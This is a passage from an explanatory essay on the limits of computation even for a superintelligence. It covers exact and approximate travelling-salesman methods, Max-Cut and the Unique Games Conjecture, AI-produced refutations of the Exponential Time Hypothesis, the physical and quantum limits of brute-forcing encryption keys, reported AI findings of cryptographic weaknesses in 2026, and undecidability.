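The method works through every possible group of visited cities, starting with the smallest. For each group and each city where the salesman might now be, it tries every city he might have come from and records the shortest total distance. With n cities, there are at most 2ⁿ groups, n current cities and n previous ones, so the method checks at most n²·2ⁿ combinations.

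This is a huge improvement on trying every tour, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about an hour for 60 cities and 400 million years for 100. Later work has barely improved on the method for general use. The best speed-up so far, described by Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set*, is a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. No one knows whether the 2 in 2ⁿ can be lowered for arbitrary distances. Fang and colleagues lower it to about 1.957 for maps on which the cities form two groups and every road joins one group to the other, which cuts the number of steps for 100 cities by a factor of about nine.

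*Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026) cites a lower bound by Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir for methods that only add distances and keep the smaller of two totals, in an order fixed in advance. When the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel, any such method needs at least 44,826,643 additions for 20 cities. Held and Karp's method uses exactly that many (the round figure n²·2ⁿ is an overestimate), so a superintelligence restricted to these operations could not use fewer. But the bound doesn't cover methods that use the actual distances to determine what can be ignored, as the best solvers do.

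### How a solver proves that a tour is the shortest

A solver can prove that a tour is the shortest without checking every other tour. A heuristic search finds a good tour, and a separate calculation finds a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. If the tour's length equals that bound, the tour is optimal.

Suppose there are three towns on each side of a mountain range. Towns on the same side are 10 km apart, and any road across the mountains is 100 km long. A tour uses two roads at each town, which makes six roads in all, so a first lower bound on its length is 6 × 10 = 60 km. Six roads totalling 60 km can give every town two roads, but they form two separate triangles, one on each side. A tour has to cross the mountains and come back, which raises the lower bound to 2 × 100 + 4 × 10 = 240 km. A tour that visits every town on one side, crosses, visits every town on the other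 side and crosses back is 240 km long, so none of the 60 possible tours is shorter.

Real solvers start from a relaxed problem that computers can solve quickly. Each city still needs two roads' worth of connections, but it may use half of one road and half of another. The answer is usually not a tour, but it is never longer than the shortest tour. The solver looks for a condition that every tour meets and this answer breaks, like the two mountain crossings, then adds the condition and solves again. When new conditions, called cutting planes, stop helping much, the solver branches. It picks a road and splits the problem in two, one for tours that use the road and one for tours that avoid it. The solver drops a branch whenever its lower bound exceeds the length of a tour already found.

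Starting with a good tour therefore makes the proof easier. The University of Waterloo describes an example with 81,998 stops in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found tours of the same length in three independent runs. The researchers then gave the solver, Concorde, a starting limit one unit longer than those tours, so that it would have to find an optimal tour again as a check. The limit let Concorde drop branches and rule out roads that no better tour could contain. About two months later, it had proved that Helsgaun's tours were already optimal.

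According to the University of Waterloo's list of records, the largest instance solved exactly grew from 49 cities in the 1950s to 64 in 1971, 2,392 in 1987 and 24,978 in 2004. The largest solved so far, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, has 85,900 points and comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories. Concorde solved it in 2005–06. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, and even Held and Karp's method would take a number of steps with more than 25,000 digits. A 100,000-city instance that draws the Mona Lisa in one continuous line remains unsolved, and solving it would set a world record, according to the university's *TSP Test Data*.

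No theorem guarantees that the number of branches will stay manageable. Someone could construct a list of cities on which Concorde runs for longer than anyone can wait. A larger instance may also be easier than a smaller one if its map has more structure to exploit.

A lower bound shows the most a route could be shortened, even if no one has proved the best route. The World TSP covers 1,904,711 cities, towns and Antarctic research bases. The best tour known, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long, 44 metres shorter than the 2021 record, according to the University of Waterloo. The lower bound, computed with Concorde in 2007, is 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible one, and a superintelligence could shorten it by at most 3,538 km out of 7.5 million.

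### Guaranteed near-best routes

The World TSP result applies to one map. An approximation method needs a guarantee that holds for every map, and such guarantees are weaker. Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* reports that computer scientists have long known how to find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

A guarantee of at most twice the shortest possible length is easier to explain. A fast method can find the set of roads with the smallest total length that connects all the cities. This total is no longer than the best tour, because removing one road from that tour still leaves all the cities connected. A driver who travels every road in the set once in each direction visits every city and covers at most twice the length of the best tour. Skipping cities already visited never lengthens the trip. The 1.5 method chooses extra roads more carefully, so the driver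 repeats less.

Both guarantees assume that going straight from one city to another never costs more than a detour. Without this assumption, approximation can be as hard as finding the best tour. Suppose there are 100 islands, with ferries between only some of them, and each ferry trip costs 1 while every other trip costs a million. A tour made entirely of ferry trips costs 100, and any other tour costs more than a million. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum could therefore be used to determine whether an all-ferry tour exists, which is NP-hard.

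On a flat map with straight-line distances, however, polynomial-time methods can find a route within 1% of the shortest, or within any other fixed percentage, though the time they need rises steeply as the percentage shrinks. So the difficulty of finding a near-best route ranges from easy to as hard as any problem in NP, depending on which distances between cities are allowed.

### The exact limit for the two-table dinner

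The dinner with two tables and too many feuds is what theorists call Max-Cut, and they now know exactly how good a guarantee for it can be. The best general method, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995, separates at least 0.878 times as many feuding pairs as the best possible seating, a number that comes from geometry.

The method first places each guest at a point on a sphere in many dimensions, pushing enemies as far apart as it can. A pair of enemies at an angle θ, seen from the centre, scores (1 − cos θ)/2, so opposite points score 1 and identical points score 0. Unlike the original problem, this one has a fast solution. Any seating can be placed on the sphere by putting one table at the north pole and the other at the south, so the method's total score is at least the number of enemy pairs that the best seating separates.

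The method then cuts the sphere in half with a random plane through its centre and seats each half at its own table. The chance that the cut separates two enemies is θ divided by 180°. At 90° the chance and the score are both one half. The chance is smallest relative to the score at about 134°, where the chance is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, a ratio of 0.878. So on average the number of enemy pairs the method separates is at least 0.878 times the total score.

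The method often does better. Three guests who all hate one another end up 120° apart and score 0.75 per pair, or 2.25 in total. The cut separates each pair with probability two thirds, so it separates two pairs on average. No seating at two tables can separate all three pairs, so this is the best possible result.

For decades, nobody knew whether a better method could raise the guarantee above 0.878. Theorists had proved that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard, but the range between the two numbers remained open. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that beating 0.878 is also NP-hard.

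To see what the conjecture claims, suppose each guest must wear one of many colours, and each rule links two guests so that either guest's colour determines the other's. One rule might pair blue for Anna with green for Ben, and red for Anna with yellow for Ben. If some choice of colours satisfies every rule, the host can easily find it by trying each colour for Anna and following the rules from guest to guest. This method fails if only 99% of the rules can hold at once, because following a single bad rule gives the wrong colour to every guest after it. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a dinner where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. Researchers then showed how this difficulty would carry over to Max-Cut and many other problems.

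OpenAI's proof of the conjecture in October 2026 came much sooner than specialists had expected. In January, Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist at the University of Maryland, had thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, described the central construction as "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband, Aaronson, published. She also pointed out that OpenAI's direct hardness proofs for the main applications do not use the conjecture. Those proofs cover Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems, in which the aim is to satisfy as many rules on a list as possible.

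The 0.878 limit for Max-Cut therefore now depends only on P ≠ NP. But hosts were already using the algorithm with the best available guarantee, so the proof did not change any seating plans.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks after the Unique Games proof, AI systems overturned a belief about hard problems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a satisfiability puzzle in which each rule involves at most three of n on-off switches. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 9 be off. The goal is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

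Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, but faster methods exist. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.69n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that any method that solves every instance needs an exponent of at least some fixed fraction of n, though that fraction may be very small.

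*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists reduced 3-SAT to other problems and so derived hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds that would hold if ETH did.

Anthropic and OpenAI refuted ETH independently. The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. Each has a running time of 2 to the power of some constant times n·log log n/√log n. As n grows, log log n/√log n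 shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. If 100 switches split into two groups of 50 and no rule involved both groups, a computer could count the settings that satisfy the rules in each group and multiply the two counts. It would have to try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split like this, because their rules connect all the switches. OpenAI's method therefore builds a family of altered puzzles, one for each position of an imaginary dial. The puzzle at zero is the original, and the puzzles at certain other positions nearly split into small groups. The count changes smoothly with the dial, as a polynomial, so the method can work out the count at zero from what it computes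 at those easier positions.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so the dial gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. With the dial at 1, the second rule involves only switch 3. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 then obey the first rule, and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The count changes linearly with the dial, with slope −2, so going back from 1 to 0 adds 2 and gives the right answer, 5. In large puzzles, most of the work is finding the slopes and dealing with the links that the dial doesn't cut.

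### How slowly the advantage grows

The new exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n only when n is enormous. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then at n = 2¹⁰⁰, log n is 100 and log log n is about 6.6. The exponent is therefore about 6.6n/√100, or 0.66n. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

| Number of switches, n | Exponent of the new method |
|---|---|
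| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00n |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.97n |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 0.90n |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 0.66n |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) | 0.32n |

On these assumptions, for a puzzle with 65,536 switches, the new method is no better than trying every setting. It overtakes the 1985 method only at about 2⁸⁶ switches, and nobody could write down a puzzle of that size.

The true constants make matters worse, but OpenAI's paper doesn't state them, so Dias and Lima calculated what different values would imply, using natural logarithms as the paper does. With a constant of 2, the general bound beats exhaustive search only above about 10³² switches. With a constant of 3, the threshold is 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and with 10 it is 10³⁵¹⁷.

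Those figures concern what the proof guarantees, and an algorithm can run faster than its guarantee. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider therefore calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm, which chooses its settings based on input size, does anything other than try every possibility. The version that achieves the main bound tries every possibility on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is about 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables.

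Anthropic's algorithm is not practical either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares it with the best existing methods and estimates that its bound is better for general 3-SAT only above 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. For sparse puzzles with as many rules as switches, the threshold was 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules, which Majdoddin, working with Claude models, lowered to 2⁴²⁰ within days of the announcement. But a usable method of this kind would need a new idea. Majdoddin also proved that, under a simplified model of running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well it is tuned.

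Both refutations are galactic algorithms, and both papers say that nobody is meant to run them. The computer scientist Alan Perlis, whom Gwern quotes, said that for every polynomial-time algorithm "there is an exponential algorithm that I would rather run". The two refutations don't even run in polynomial time, so someone with a real 3-SAT puzzle has even more reason to prefer an exponential method.

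### What changed for the salesman

Most of the lower bounds that theorists derived from ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows the exponent for 3-SAT to grow slightly more slowly than n, but rules out n to the power 0.99, for example. The new algorithms don't contradict it. For cities on a flat map, ETH had ruled out any exact method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n to the power 0.49. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

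Theorists had used a stronger relative of ETH to argue that methods for finding near-best routes on flat maps could not be made much faster as the salesman demands more accuracy. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) lists this among the results that now need a new foundation. It suggests that the algebraic ideas in the refutations might lead to faster methods, which would be surprising, "though so were the claimed refutations of ETH themselves".

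For arbitrary distances, there is no obvious way to use the new algorithms to find tours faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies the obstacle for a group of related problems, whose solutions have to be connected. Three switches are enough to express a local rule, but connectedness depends on the whole solution, and a natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n switches. Tours raise the same difficulty because they have to form a single loop. With n log n switches, the new exponent is about n·√log n·log log n, which is more than n, so the method from 1962 would be faster.

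Concorde solved the 85,900-point instance while theorists were using ETH to prove how hard such problems must be. Refuting ETH has not raised that record. The structure of the map matters far more to a salesman who wants a route than whether ETH is true. A forecaster who wants to know what a superintelligence could never do has more reason to care about the refutation. For 27 years, ETH was a standard reason to believe that certain searches must take exponential time, but it was never proved, and a machine much weaker than a superintelligence showed that it was false.

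## Wishing for someone else's secret key

Encryption is a deliberate attempt to make a message impossible to read without its key, whereas nobody arranged the world's cities to make a salesman's route hard to find. If encryption works, even a superintelligence should be unable to grant the wish to read a message without its key.

### Two kinds of key

Secret-key encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used system is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Someone who encrypts a file with AES on one machine needs the same key to read it on another, as Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* Two strangers therefore have to agree on a key without letting an eavesdropper copy it.

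Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. In practice, the sender encrypts the file with AES, then locks the AES key with the public key.

In RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, the pair of keys comes from two secret prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, their product is 33. The owner publishes 33 together with another number, here 3. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power of 7, which is the private key, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. To calculate the private key, the owner subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results (2 × 10 = 20), then finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into its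 primes could do the same. Splitting 33 is easy, but the keys in common use have 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

A guess at either kind of key is easy to check. You can check two primes by multiplying them, and an AES key by trying it on the scrambled file and seeing whether readable text comes out. So a practical method for solving every problem in NP would also find keys.

One cipher, the one-time pad, makes it impossible to check whether a guessed key is right. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and each letter of the key shifts one letter of the text. An eavesdropper who tries every key on a scrambled five-letter word gets every possible five-letter word, including both HELLO and LATER, and can't tell which is right. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the scrambled message reveals nothing about the original except its length, so even a superintelligence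 could only guess. One-time pads are rare because the two parties must share in advance a random key as long as all the text they will ever send, and they can never reuse any of it.

### The energy cost of trying every key

A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

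Suppose a machine erases only one bit for each key it tries, although a real test would erase thousands. Trying all 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each would take about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use all the Sun's output for nearly 3 × 10²² years. Cooling the machine to the temperature of deep space would cut this to 2.5 × 10²⁰ years, but the Sun will shine for only about 10¹⁰ years in total.

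Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a machine that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. The search would still take about 28 billion years, twice the present age of the universe, even if every one of Earth's roughly 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms were a computer testing a billion keys a second.

Physical limits protect a 128-bit key less than a 256-bit one. At the Landauer limit, 2¹²⁸ erasures would take only about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Present hardware uses far more energy than that. A leading supercomputer performs about 10¹⁸ steps a second on some 20 megawatts, so 2¹²⁸ steps would take it 11 trillion years and as much energy as humanity now consumes in about 10 million years. A superintelligence that designed far better chips could enormously reduce the energy needed, but no improvement in chips would be enough to search through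 all 256-bit keys.

### Grover's quantum search

In 1996, the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way for a quantum computer to search N possibilities in about √N steps. For a 256-bit key, that is 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the keys at once, in which each key has an amplitude, a number that may be positive or negative. Measuring the machine produces a single key, and the chance of getting any particular key is the square of its amplitude. At the start, all the amplitudes are equal, so measuring would be no better than guessing. In each round of Grover's method, the machine first runs the test for a correct key, which flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that a value 3 below the average becomes 3 above it.

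With four keys, each amplitude starts at ½. The flip changes the right key's amplitude to −½, and the average of the four falls to ¼. The right key is now ¾ below the average, so the reflection moves it to ¾ above, which is 1. The other three are ¼ above the average and move to 0. After this one round, a measurement gives the right key with certainty. With more keys, each round has a smaller effect, and the right key's amplitude approaches 1 after about 0.8 × √N rounds.

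Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if testing keys is its only source of information. Their argument starts with running any such method on a lock that no key opens. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1 at each test, so at least one of the N keys has a square that averages no more than 1/N over the whole run, which corresponds to an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. If the lock is changed so that this key opens it, the machine's state changes by at most about 2/√N per test on average, and by at most about 2T/√N after T tests. Unless T is comparable to √N, the machine ends in almost the same state as when no key worked, and measuring it cannot reliably reveal the key.

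This is a lower bound like the one for twenty questions. It holds for a superintelligence because it covers every possible strategy for choosing which keys to test. The table applies the bound to the two key lengths, assuming an ordinary computer tests 10¹⁸ keys a second and a quantum computer performs a billion rounds a second. The quantum speed is very generous, since each round has to run the whole cipher.

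| Key length | Keys to try | Ordinary search | Grover rounds | Grover search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years | about 2⁶⁴ | about 500 years |
| 256 bits | 2²⁵⁶ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years | about 2¹²⁸ | about 10²² years |

Dividing the search among many quantum computers speeds it up only by the square root of their number. If a million of them share the keys, each has a millionth as many to search, but they finish only a thousand times sooner because the search time grows with the square root of the number of keys. Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no other way of dividing the work does better. Finding a 256-bit key within a century would take about 10⁴⁰ machines. Even if each weighed only a gram, together they would weigh several million times as much as the Sun.

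Doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits defends against Grover's method. It squares the number of possible keys, which cancels the quantum saving, and adds only about 40% to the work of encrypting a file.

### Real ciphers have structure

All these limits assume that the attacker can learn only by trying keys. But a real cipher is a published algorithm that anyone can study for shortcuts, and the lower bound on quantum search does not rule out such shortcuts.

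A shortcut can make factoring much faster. You could find the prime factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, which would give the answer on the 23rd prime. But if you notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², you can write it at once as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97. This works because the two primes are close together, so the makers of RSA keys choose primes that are further apart. Other shortcuts are harder to avoid. Trying every possible factor of a 2,048-bit key would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, but the best published method is usually estimated to take about 2¹¹² steps.

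Shor's algorithm offers a much better shortcut than Grover's. It factors numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. It also works against elliptic curve cryptography, a public-key method from the 1980s that relies on arithmetic with points on a curve. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to run on ordinary computers but withstand quantum ones.

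Nobody has proved that any public-key system in use is hard to break. A proof that no polynomial-time method can recover the private key would also show that P ≠ NP, which would be a major result in mathematics.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that these systems are secure. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and most theorists doubt that it is. P ≠ NP also concerns only the worst case, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key its users generate. Some lattice systems, a family of post-quantum ciphers, partly address this second problem. Theorists have proved that a fast way to break their typical keys would also solve the hardest instances of a related problem, though nobody has proved that the related problem is hard.

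A proof that P = NP would not necessarily break any ciphers either. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer whom Basu and Sabin interviewed, said that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". The method might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be too slow to use. Knodel (2026) similarly warns in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a cipher that depends on it.

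Cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks instead of proof. If capable people have tried for years to break a system and failed, it is probably hard for people like them to break. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician could do.

### What AI systems found in 2026

The weakness of that evidence became clear in July. HAWK was a candidate for a post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which let anyone confirm who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, then found a flaw that roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the flaw cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and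 withdrew the scheme.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also reports a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The AES result shows that secret-key ciphers also have structure that attacks can exploit, although full AES remains unbroken.

In September, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic engineer, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The software factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. It used a known shortcut, which AI helped to run efficiently. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* (2026) describes this as brute force, but trying every possible factor would have taken around 2⁴⁴⁸ divisions. By the standard formula for this shortcut, a 2,048-bit key would take about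 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years, so the record poses little threat to current keys unless someone finds a better method.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures made with old 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor such keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

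The four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November were all on lattice cryptography (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*), although rumours had been spreading that an AI company had broken RSA altogether. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy on a flat sheet, but in hundreds of dimensions it seems very hard without the secret key, which acts as a good set of directions. Two of the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency.

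One of the four papers uses that extra structure in a quantum attack. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation, but even those are far beyond practical reach.

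The attack matters more for how its running time grows. With a fixed number of components, it takes about n to the power of some constant times log n steps, where n is the size of each component. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Both standards use n = 256. If the constant were 1, the formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, so nearly all of the attack's computation comes from factors that the formula leaves out. A better version of the attack might reduce them. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

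The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the systems without the extra structure. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. An AI's failure to break a cipher is stronger evidence of security if the AI has broken similar ones, and stronger still if its developers disclose how extensive the attempt was. The panel asked AI companies to publish this information.

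On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to the agencies' *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that this guidance listed several encryption methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told companies to assume that the warning applied to anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

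Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. They plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

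The system may be elliptic curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report from 7 December, based on unnamed sources. According to that report, AI models had found a vulnerability in a "weaker version" of the system that could be exploited without a quantum computer. Nobody has said publicly how serious the weakness is. If the report is right, specialists had missed it for decades, even though the system is one of the most heavily studied in the world.

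Less news of this kind may reach the public in future. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites reports from Axios and Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped their research on breaking encryption after the Trump administration asked them to. He expects Chinese models to have the same ability in about a year. A pause delays the discovery of weaknesses in encryption without removing them.

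The encryption also has to hold for as long as the secret matters. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Changing to a better cipher protects future messages but not the copies an eavesdropper has already stored. Someone who encrypts medical records with RSA or elliptic curves today is counting on no person or machine finding a practical way to break the encryption during the patients' lifetimes.

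Defenders can reduce this risk by combining algorithms. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually alongside an older algorithm. To read traffic protected by both, an attacker would have to break both, which a superintelligence might manage.

### Getting the secret another way

A person who wishes for someone else's key usually wants what it protects, and there are often easier ways to get that. Claude Mythos Preview found mistakes in the code that implements cryptographic algorithms before it found flaws in the algorithms themselves. An attacker can exploit a coding mistake without solving a hard mathematical problem. *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, an essay from the period of Edward Snowden's leaks about the agency, includes networks among the places "where the real vulnerabilities are" and where the NSA spends most of its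 effort.

People are often a weak point too. Suppose a password of eight random lowercase letters unlocks a 256-bit key. There are only about 209 billion such passwords, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need at most three and a half minutes. An attacker could also read the message on the recipient's phone after the recipient has unlocked it, or persuade the recipient to hand it over. A superintelligence that was good at finding software bugs or at persuasion could do these things without any advance in mathematics, and without the energy needed to try every key.

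In some cases, breaking the cipher is the only way left to read the data. Suppose the owner of an AES-encrypted drive has died, the 256-bit key was fully random, and the chip that held the only copy has burned. There is nobody to trick and no working device to break into. A superintelligence could read the drive only if AES has a shortcut that nobody has found, and nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists.

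## Wishing for the answer to any mathematical question

Whether there is a shortcut for breaking AES encryption and whether a delivery route is the shortest are both mathematical questions. Someone with a machine that answered every mathematical question correctly could use it to grant many other wishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such machine can exist.

### Questions that no machine can settle

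Turing considered a program that could tell whether any other program would stop or run forever. Suppose somebody has written one, called H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always prints the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer can then use H to build a second program, T. Given the text of any program, T runs H on that program, with the program's own text as the input. If H prints "stops", T goes into an endless loop, and if H prints "runs forever", T stops.

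When T runs on its own text, it runs forever if H prints "stops", and it stops if H prints "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The argument assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers programs of any length by any author, including a superintelligence that runs on a computer. Some questions in ordinary mathematics are also questions about whether a program stops. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on until it finds a counterexample will stop only if the conjecture is false.

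Turing's theorem rules out a single method that answers every yes-or-no mathematical question, but each question on its own has a program that answers it correctly. That program is either "print yes" or "print no", even if nobody knows which. The theorem also allows a machine that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer.

Kurt Gödel had already found a limit on proofs in 1931. A formal proof starts from fixed axioms and applies fixed rules, so a computer can check each step. His incompleteness theorem implies that if such a system covers ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements, there are true statements it cannot prove. This also follows from Turing's result. A computer could go through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it never stops. If one of these always existed, the search would solve the halting problem.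 So for some program, neither exists. That program must run forever, because if it stopped, a record of its run would prove that it did.

Adding the missing fact as an axiom produces a new system with its own gap. Some gaps involve questions that mathematicians already cared about. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. A superintelligence could propose an axiom that settled the question, but somebody would still have to decide whether to accept it.

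In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Trying all the whole numbers eventually finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends. By 1970, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich had proved that no method works for every equation. Problems like this are called undecidable, and AI has added to the list of them.

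The problem changes if other numbers count as solutions. The equation 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers, and x² = 2 has only irrational solutions. For fractions, the problem stayed open until October 2026, when OpenAI proved that it is undecidable too, as Bill Gasarch recounts on Computational Complexity. For all real numbers, Alfred Tarski found a method that always gives the right answer, but it needs "an inconceivably great amount of time", according to a 1985 Soviet magazine article that Gasarch quotes.

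### Proofs of limited length

Someone who wants a proof also needs it to be short enough to find. In a fixed formal system, it is always decidable whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, because a machine could try every string up to that length. But with 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols.

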